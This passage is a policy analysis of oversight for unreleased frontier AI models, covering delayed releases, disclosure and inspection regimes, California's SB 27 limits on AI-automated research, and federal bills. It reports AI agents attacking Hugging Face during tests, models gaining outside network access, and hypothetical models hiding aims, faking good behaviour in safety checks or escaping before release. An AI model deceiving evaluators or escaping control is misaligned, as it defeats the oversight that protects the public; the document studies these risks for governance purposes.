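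Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that early signs of the model's ability worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, to look for signs that the model might damage internal systems. Staff then used the model for six weeks before Anthropic announced it. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff got Mythos Preview. Fable 5 passes some questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

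No law on model release caused this delay, and Anthropic says its own safety policy did not require it. But the case shows that a company can withhold a model from the public for months while its staff benefit from it. Government restrictions can have the same effect. On 12 June, the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order named only those two models, and the America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor finished training later that month and did not face the same controls.

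Some models may never be released. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, had not released any model when the institute wrote its essay. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry about models that may be too powerful to ever release.

### Is it safer to hold a model back?

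The main argument for holding a model back is that defenders can use it first. Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview maintain important software, and early access let them look for flaws and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. This increase is what one would expect if the partners were using their early access well, though other models and other work probably contributed to it.

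This advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that the best models with published weights matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the newer figure holds for Mythos Preview, defenders had until between August and November. They may have had longer, because the institute warns that its result does not show whether open models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

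Publishing a fix for a security flaw can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Early access is therefore most useful when software companies can deliver updates quickly.

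*Beware delaying public deployment*, a self-described tentative essay from AI Futures Notes, argues against delaying release. If the public sees only weak models while a company builds much stronger ones, the eventual release is a larger jump, and society has had less experience to prepare for it. Outside researchers also have less chance to discover how the strongest models fail. Meanwhile, only a few people can use a powerful technology. Giving selected partners access helps, but the company or the government still chooses the partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that "a narrow few" increasingly decide who may use these models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

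AI Futures Notes adds that loss of control could happen before release, so delaying release may not prevent it. If a company uses an internal model to automate its research, that model helps determine how its successor behaves. A model with hidden aims could pass them on to its successor, which might be capable enough to fake good behaviour in a safety check or to escape before release. No known model can do all of this, so the argument is about future systems, but it is a good reason not to rely on a check at release to control them.

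According to AI Futures Notes, delaying a model's release probably reduces misuse in the first weeks or months, has an unclear effect on it over one to five years, and is probably harmful after that. It acknowledges that public release has a serious drawback, because it helps competitors speed up their own AI research. It still recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It even favors releasing models that can automate AI research before companies use them for that research.

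A short delay is easier to justify when someone is using the time to reduce a danger, such as when defenders fix specific flaws before the release of a model with dangerous hacking skills. A company that thinks a model is too dangerous for outsiders should have to explain why it is safe enough for hundreds of employees and the company's own systems.

### The burden on research and small developers

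The most common objection to earlier duties is that they would slow research. Researchers constantly train variants of a model, and most fail. If each needed official approval, a laboratory might spend more time waiting than experimenting. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a badly drawn boundary between research and regulated use could discourage useful experiments.

A duty to report burdens a company much less than a duty to wait. Delaney and colleagues would let a company reuse recent test results, and a routine report could mostly restate the last one if little had changed. Compute and revenue thresholds can exempt universities and startups, but they would also miss a small developer that builds something dangerous cheaply.

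The cost of reporting is uncertain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. They do not estimate the staff or money involved.

There is better evidence on whether regulation delays products. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The study tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Because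 the study covers only product releases, it does not show how much a duty on internal models would slow research.

### What to disclose without helping rivals or thieves

Companies also object that reports would reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses. That risk depends on what they have to report. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of disclosure about any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, writing training data, testing other models or maintaining core systems. The disclosures would apply whether or not customers can use the same model.

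| Category | What the company would disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; how internal models differ from public ones; share of computing power they use | Outsiders can notice a sudden jump in ability | Rivals learn about research plans and may speed up |
| **Usage** | Tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an accident might spread | Rivals learn how the company works, and the public may object to how little people supervise |
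| **Safeguards** | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misbehaviour | Experts can find weaknesses | Thieves, or a misbehaving model, learn what to avoid |
| **Governance** | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report concerns and how the company responds | Outsiders can see whether anyone is responsible for stopping a dangerous use | A company may avoid examining itself, or excuse weak rules by pointing to a rival's weaker ones |

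Much of this information is less sensitive in summary. A company could publish the percentage growth in its internal computing without giving the total. It could also tell regulators about a new model immediately and the public later. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish between training a model to behave well and the safeguards that catch it if it doesn't. Describing the training seldom helps an attacker, but describing exactly what a monitor looks for might, so those details belong in a confidential report.

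A confidential report can still embarrass a company in front of its regulator. If the company reports that nobody reviews the code an internal agent writes, officials may demand changes. Those demands are a burden on the company, but prompting them is one of the purposes of the report.

If companies cannot disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would have them disclose four things first: what misbehaviour they monitor and how they would respond, how their internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards they use, and how much human experts review changes to the training of frontier models. The last is especially useful because an unnoticed error or act of sabotage in training could affect every later model. But the percentage of changes reviewed could mislead on its own, because an expert who approves hundreds a day may understand very few of them.

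### Models that keep changing

Because staff keep changing internal models, a report on one can be out of date within weeks. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The 90-day deadline limits how long a series of small changes can go unreported, but the company still decides which changes are significant. Charnock and colleagues admit that nobody has yet defined "significant" well.

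Kwon and Casper describe two other kinds of trigger. The first would start a duty when a model does work the company relies on, gets access to sensitive systems, or runs with reduced safeguards. These conditions are closely related to the danger, but officials would depend on the company to admit meeting one. The second would start a duty once staff had used a set amount of computing power to run the model. Officials could check that more easily, and it would limit how long a company could call its use "testing". But it might cover a harmless model that summarises thousands of documents and miss a dangerous one that staff use only briefly.

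A law could use both, with the computing limit as a backstop. Companies could also log every important change so that an inspector could reconstruct what a model was able to do on a given day.

### Checking what outsiders cannot see

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can leave out bad news about a model nobody else can examine. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report creates a written record that others could use against them. But that record deters companies only if somebody is likely to discover the truth. Kwon and Casper suggest personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models, but they note that enforcement would still rely heavily on whistleblowers.

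Even an honest report may rest on limited evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to be useful. Readers of the report can see that the survey was small, but they would need access to the model to gather better evidence.

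METR's pilot study at four companies in early 2026 shows that companies can give outside evaluators access to internal models. The companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The companies could not veto the final report.

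The companies had other ways to limit the study. Any of them could have left without the public finding out, and each could remove private information about itself. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to its conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. An inspector with legal powers would not need a company's invitation, and evaluators based inside a company could see even more.

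Lawmakers can choose between public reports, confidential reports and inspections, or combine them.

| | Public report | Confidential report to a regulator | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Burden** | Low once the company has a routine | Moderate, and the regulator needs experts to read it | High for both sides |
| **Trade secrets** | Rivals can read whatever it contains | Safe if the regulator's own security is good | Inspectors see secrets, but the documents can stay on site |
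| **Help to thieves** | Greatest, so security details must stay out | Small, though the regulator's files become a target | Small, though more people gain access |
| **Constant change** | Soon out of date | Soon out of date unless changes trigger updates | Inspectors can see the current model |
| **Verification** | Outsiders can criticise the claims but not test them | Officials can ask questions but rely on the company's data | Officials can read logs and run their own tests |
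| **Public knowledge** | High | None unless officials publish a summary | None unless officials publish their findings |

The methods work best together. A short public report gives journalists and researchers something to challenge, a confidential report contains the details, and inspections give companies a reason to make both accurate. Because inspections are expensive, officials could reserve them for the few companies with the most capable models. The America First Policy Institute proposes a cheaper first step: monthly reports to security agencies on each company's best undisclosed model, including its test scores and the computing power devoted to it. These reports would at least show officials which models to ask about.

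### Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories

Supporters of earlier duties often compare AI with nuclear power and pathogen research. The nuclear comparison is a response to the claim that inspection is incompatible with trade secrets. Kwon and Casper note that inspectors at American nuclear plants have real-time access to monitoring data. In frontier AI, as in nuclear power, a few organisations run large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide.

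The comparison is weaker for what inspectors would measure. Engineers know what temperature and pressure a reactor can withstand, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous a model is. Nuclear inspectors can also weigh fuel to check whether any is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so an inspector could find every file in place after a theft. A reactor's design also stays largely the same for decades, while an AI company may change its main internal model several times a year.

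Pathogen research is a closer match in some ways. A tiny sample can multiply, much as one copy of a model can become thousands, and an experiment can produce a pathogen more dangerous than the original. But laboratories usually know which organism they are handling and can base their precautions on experience with it, whereas an AI developer has to choose precautions for a new model before anyone knows everything it can do.

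Isolation also costs an AI company more than it costs a virus laboratory. The laboratory can still do its research in a sealed room, but an AI company wants its internal model to write code, run experiments and use the company's systems, so sealing it off would remove most of its commercial value. Rules copied from pathogen research would suit the testing of a new model, when isolation is practical. Once staff rely on the model for daily work, regulators would need to focus on what it is permitted to do and who monitors it.

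## Proposed limits on using new models to build the next ones

Using a new internal model to help build its successor has drawn more attention from lawmakers than any other internal use, and several proposals from late 2026 would restrict it. Like a capability rule, they cover only the largest developers and the most advanced models, but they limit how a company uses a model internally, whether or not it has released the model.

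### Why the proposals focus on AI research

A model that speeds up AI research can start a feedback loop. It writes code and runs experiments that help its developer finish the next model sooner, and that model is even better at research. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems building their own more capable successors.

A company can use a new model to build the next one without releasing either. It could sell the same model for a year while developing several generations of internal models, and a regulator who looked only at products would see no change until the company launched the latest one. A ban on superintelligence might not prevent this either, because a model can be very useful for AI research long before it outperforms people at most tasks.

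Nobody knows how fast AI would improve if each model helped build the next. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and a model that writes code ten times faster than a person still has to wait for training runs to finish. Some supporters of new limits still expect this process to start soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on new California bills, writes that recursive self-improvement could well be less than a year away. At the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one member's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, and several colleagues' medians fall later that year. These are personal forecasts by people who want the limits, but some AI company employees are worried too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI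 development.

### What California's SB 27 would do

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. At a press conference that day, Becker said that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it", according to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

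*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment, details the bill's terms, which apply to a "very large frontier developer". This means one that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including staff pay, in the past 12 months. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

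| Measure | Start | What it would do | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | 1 April 2027 | Limit the share of a developer's computing power that goes to frontier AI research | The percentage |
| Waiting period | 1 April 2027 | Stop a developer from using a new model for frontier AI research | The length |
| State powers | July 2027 | Let the Office of Emergency Services slow progress in other ways, or require a minimum share of computing for safety | Which limits the Office would choose |
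| Independent checks | 1 October 2028 | Verify the developers' reports | The cost |

The waiting period starts when the developer last changed the model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. But the developer may not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains frontier models. The rule applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

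This avoids having to decide when internal "deployment" begins, since a change to the weights leaves a dated record. Further training also restarts the waiting period, so a company that kept adjusting its best research model might never be able to use it for research. The rule partly answers Lorica's question about an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. The engineer could use an older model but not one finished last week. Lifland and colleagues think the definition is good but perhaps too vague to enforce.

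The waiting period also reverses the effect of a safety review before release, which lets staff use a new model while the public waits. Under SB 27, customers could use a new model on its first day, while the developer's own researchers would have to wait. The company would therefore gain less from keeping a model secret and would have a good reason to sell it, because sales would be one of the few ways to profit from the model during the wait.

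The compute cap would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to research on new capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that cuts this share from 66% to 20%. The company can use the freed chips for other work, and in the example 51% of its computing then goes to serving customers. Such a cut would reduce research computing by about 70% at first. But the cap doesn't limit the total, so research computing would return to its earlier level once the company had 3.3 times as many chips.

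The state could respond by lowering the cap. Focal News reports that the Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Before changing either limit, the Office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a summary of Becker's announcement.

SB 27 would also require developers to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" describing what their frontier models can do, how they divide their computing power, and how much their employees say in surveys that AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues expect the reports to account for only a small part of the bill's effect, apart from their use in checking compliance. But unlike SB 53's confidential summaries, the reports would give the public regular information about models it cannot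 use.

### How much time a wait would buy

Suppose that each new model does AI research twice as fast as the one before it, so that four generations take 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months, or 7.5 months in all. A 2.5-month wait before work on each generation would add 10 months, for a total of 17.5. These numbers are illustrative, and the total would be shorter if any progress occurred during the waits.

The second row of the table below shows that case, and the next two rows relax the assumption. In one, the company continues its research with older models that have completed their own waits. In the other, it has a small model that is exempt from the rule and works at 80% of the speed of its newest large one. The last row replaces the wait with a compute cap that halves the speed of research.

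| Case | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Wait, no progress meanwhile | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 17.5 |
| Wait, older models in use | 5.25 | 3.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 11.75 |
| Wait, exempt small model in use | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| Compute cap, no wait | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

If no progress is made during the wait, the first generation takes about 60% longer and the fourth takes six times as long, because a fixed delay adds proportionally more time as research speeds up. The cap slows every generation in the same proportion, so it adds more delay at the start but lets the acceleration continue. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) similarly find the cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both,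 the cap for its immediate effect and the wait for its long-term one.

Another option is a freeze, which would bar any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research. Unlike a waiting period, a freeze would not expire after a few months, and it would combine a capability threshold with a limit on internal use more directly than anything in SB 27. But while a waiting period needs only a date, a freeze would require officials to measure capability accurately enough to decide which models were above the threshold.

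The older-model row is closer to SB 27, which would let a developer keep using any model whose wait had ended. In that case, the rule causes a delay of about four months instead of ten. With the exempt small model, the delay is less than six weeks.

### Support and criticism from the AI Futures Project

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development. They hope, "quite optimistically", that it might provide a year or so for safety research and for agreeing on longer-lasting federal and international limits. They disclose that they advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and are still in contact with it. Their support is therefore less independent, but their criticisms carry more weight because they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the flaws in a bill they want to pass.

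Their main objection is to the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP. Methods improve so quickly that a new small model can probably outperform larger models that are old enough to have passed the required wait of several months. A developer could avoid much of the delay by using the small model for its AI research, as in the fourth row of the table, and might avoid the compute cap the same way. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would subject many harmless models to the limits, but only at the few companies that SB 27 covers, so it would not burden universities or startups.

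The definition of a covered developer has a similar weakness. Only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so a company could move research to smaller models and perhaps no longer be covered by the law. It could also let others do the research. Developers may sell a new model at once, which discourages secrecy but also lets a startup below the threshold buy access and immediately use the model for AI research. The startup's discoveries might then get back to the developer.

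Lifland and colleagues also worry that the bill would come too late and do too little. April 2027 would be very fast for a new law, but it is only a month before the earliest of the group's median dates for a superhuman AI researcher. The bill also does not yet give the percentage for the cap or the length of the wait, which could be a week or six months under its current structure, so nobody can say how much it would slow AI development.

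### Can anyone check the limits?

A compute cap depends on the company's records of how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen propose that a company log every job on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip, the model, the user and the purpose. The company would convert usage on different chips to a common measure, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the share of compute that went to each.

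Some jobs would be hard to sort. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it safer, but it also makes it more useful for research. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would look for loopholes. They argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That estimate is encouraging, but Dean and Larsen are assessing their own method.

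SB 27 is weaker on this point. It would let each developer choose how to measure its computing power. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could choose the method and assign its chips to make its research share look as small as possible. Independent checks on the reports would not begin until 18 months after the cap, and the state could not do its own audits before then. Even the 17.5-month sequence in the example would finish about two weeks before the checks started if it began on 1 April 2027.

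The penalties are civil. The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to comply, and could seek fines for each violation on each day. The maximum daily fine would be the greater of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. A daily fine of $1 million would hardly deter the largest developers, so whether the fines deter them depends largely on that percentage.

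Bonta has at least shown he is willing to sue a frontier developer. In November, his office took OpenAI to court, alleging it had failed to adequately secure and monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI had since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's own wait

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a similar wait in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines federal legislation based on five principles:

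- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Models would undergo testing and auditing, including by outsiders.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- "Speed limits" would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.
- The government would help to set the pace of frontier development, with the power to block risky training.

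The 2.5-month wait in the example is the middle of Amodei's range. His wait would apply to a much stronger model, so someone would have to decide how much stronger a model must be. A company might divide one large improvement into several small ones to avoid the wait. SB 27's rule is stricter in this respect, because any change to a frontier model's weights starts a wait, but it would also delay the use of a model that is barely better than the last.

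Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development. He thinks a pause is infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Under his earlier three-step plan, from September, companies would admit evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

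Foreign competition is a problem for his speed limit as well as for a ban. A wait that actually added ten months would use up the six-month American lead Scher and colleagues estimated, unless American companies made enough progress during the wait or China adopted similar limits.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, reports that the company applies a 14-day version of the speed limit. In the example, four such waits would add less than two months even if all research stopped during them. Two weeks is enough for another round of tests but much too short for society to adapt to a new model. A company acting alone also has a reason to keep its wait short, since its competitors can use their new models immediately. A legal requirement would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covered.

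### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei wants outside evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These "embedded evaluators" could ask staff questions, read internal records and notice when a model changed, without waiting for the next report. They could also compare a document with what staff and models were doing, which METR could not do in its October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims. During a waiting period, they could look for hidden aims in a new model before it could influence its successor.

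The arrangement also has weaknesses. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, and evaluators who work beside its staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them. Each evaluator is also another person a spy could recruit. The White House Accord supports similar steps across the industry but does not make them legally binding.

Another California bill, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Mowshowitz describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. It would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. If both bills passed, AB 1's evaluators could help cover the period before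 SB 27's independent checks begin, provided they started work sooner and had access to the computing records.

A third proposal, SB 11, would go further than either bill. Mowshowitz notes that it would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, in a package that also includes plans for emergency shutdowns. A moratorium would avoid arguments over the right percentage or number of days, but it would depend more heavily on the definition of self-improving AI, because any work that met the definition would have to stop.

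### Would the limits protect the leading companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). An established company might welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, or a slower pace that protected its lead. The objection deserves attention when the chief executive of a leading developer helps design the rules.

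Mowshowitz answers the same charge against the California bills by arguing that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for small rivals, because a startup that spends $50 million a year on research would face neither SB 27's cap nor its wait and could catch up while the leaders slowed down.

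The reply is less convincing for a large newcomer. A 20% cap on the share of computing used for research might require little change from a company that uses most of its chips to serve customers, but a new laboratory with no products would have to find another use for 80% of the chips it bought for research. The cap could therefore protect companies with many customers from serious new competitors. A waiting period has less of this bias, because it delays every covered developer's new model by the same amount.

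Support from employees is some evidence that the limits are more than a business strategy, since the limits would slow down many employees' own work. According to Mowshowitz, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both California bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls them urgent and hopes Google will support them. But these are personal views, and employees who own shares in their company may benefit if the rules protect its lead.

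### Which dangers the limits would reduce

A waiting period and a compute cap would mainly reduce the danger that capabilities rise faster than anyone can test or control them. They would also give a company more time to find out whether a model was misbehaving before it could pass a flaw to its successor. If these limits delayed the most dangerous models, they would also delay the most dangerous uses of those models, including misuse by a company's own leaders.

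The proposed limits would do less to prevent loss of control over models that already exist. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests of their hacking skills, and SB 27 would let a developer evaluate a new model throughout the waiting period. The developer would still need to contain and monitor its agents during those tests. An employee could also use a new model for a cyberattack without breaking the rule on AI research, though an embedded evaluator might notice. Outsiders could use the model for attacks too, once the developer sold them access.

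Neither SB 27's cap nor its waiting period protects stored weights from theft. A thief who copied a new model could use it for AI research immediately, while the company that trained it still had to wait. The limits would help indirectly if companies used the extra months to improve their security, since the strongest defences may take years to build, but neither limit requires them to.

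## How national governments have responded to both concerns

California's proposed limits would come from a single state, but a model that escapes or is stolen could do harm anywhere. As of December 2026, no national government was known to have banned superintelligence or restricted the use of new models in AI research. The US federal government relied on voluntary testing, a nonbinding safety pact, and one emergency order against a single company. Members of Congress had proposed much stronger rules, but none had become law.

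### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would investigate extreme capability without banning it. According to the bill tracker Legisletter, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Officials would look for signs of superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. Sanders and Casar removed similar "match or exceed" wording from their ban. The wording matters less in this bill, because a system that meets the definition would be studied further and its developer would not face prison.

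The department would also prepare options for extreme cases, including nationalisation. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with proposals for monitoring hardware and cloud computing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Kwon and Casper are right that the bill's main prohibition applies only at release. But the fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to a developer that refuses to take part in the programme, and a company counts as a developer once it starts a training run above the threshold. So officials could fine a company for withholding the weights of an unreleased model, if they knew enough to ask for them. To release a model, a developer only has to participate in the programme. By Legisletter's account, nothing in the bill would stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly in every test.

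Legisletter records no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Much as under SB 53, the framework would cover the security of unreleased weights and catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office,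 developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.

The draft goes beyond California's law mainly by having licensed private auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would get $100 million a year and the power to license these auditors. The Commerce Department could also set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI commentary, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed up to that point.

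None of the catastrophic-risk provisions that Bullock lists would let officials stop a model. Bullock also finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. The draft's whistleblower section would protect only employees who reported a violation of federal law, so someone who reported a dangerous but legal experiment would have no federal protection.

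### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised and much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations but places more duties on larger developers.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Report incidents within 72 hours; publish a report when releasing a model |
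| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; send officials a summary of internal-use risk every three months; have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Accept continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

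The outside organisation would go beyond the yearly auditor's compliance check by judging whether the framework and other safeguards were good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Its work would explicitly cover internal use, and it would report to the company and the government at least every six months.

The bill also defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack within 72 hours if at least one of the models involved had used more than 10^26 operations. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could still argue that its agents had merely exploited a badly built test.

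Of the federal measures described here, the FRONTIER Act would give the government the clearest power to stop an unreleased model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if any of these posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 covers. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. An outside organisation that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

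An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, normally, new models trained largely on its outputs. Without this rule, a company could evade an order by slightly changing the weights or training a close copy. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The emergency power has limits that matter for unreleased models. It covers development, release and internal use, but not storage. The Secretary could make better security a condition of using a model, but a company that stopped using it might be able to leave the weights poorly protected. The standard for using the power is also high. An official who waited for proof of imminent catastrophe might act too late, as OpenAI did even though it had far more information about its own agents.

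Most of the bill's duties, like those in SB 53, would not apply to a well-funded laboratory that has no revenue. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

LegiScan's legislative record *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

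### Should federal rules replace state rules?

Both of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals would preempt, or override, state law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that sponsors want to spare companies a patchwork of requirements. That argument is fairly weak for the existing frontier AI laws, because California, New York and Illinois copied most of their requirements from the same template. It would be stronger if many more states passed laws with conflicting definitions and deadlines.

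Bullock makes a better case for federal rules, arguing that states lack the capacity to enforce complicated ones. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient to win business. A federal agency could license auditors, set standards for their work and remove bad ones. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and the state can't realistically demand a better one. Bullock adds that the federal government needs to build expertise early, because it would have to handle any serious national security threat from AI and couldn't hire and train the necessary staff in a few days.

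One argument against federal preemption of state AI laws is that states have passed frontier laws and Congress has not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that preemption turns the current minimum "into a federal ceiling". If Congress adopted a modest standard and then did nothing for years, states could not respond to new dangers. Some conservatives also object. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

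The June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, so the clause would have mainly affected state rules for unreleased models. DLA Piper (2026) found that the clause could override all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office said it would also override California's training-data law, which covers models of any capability.

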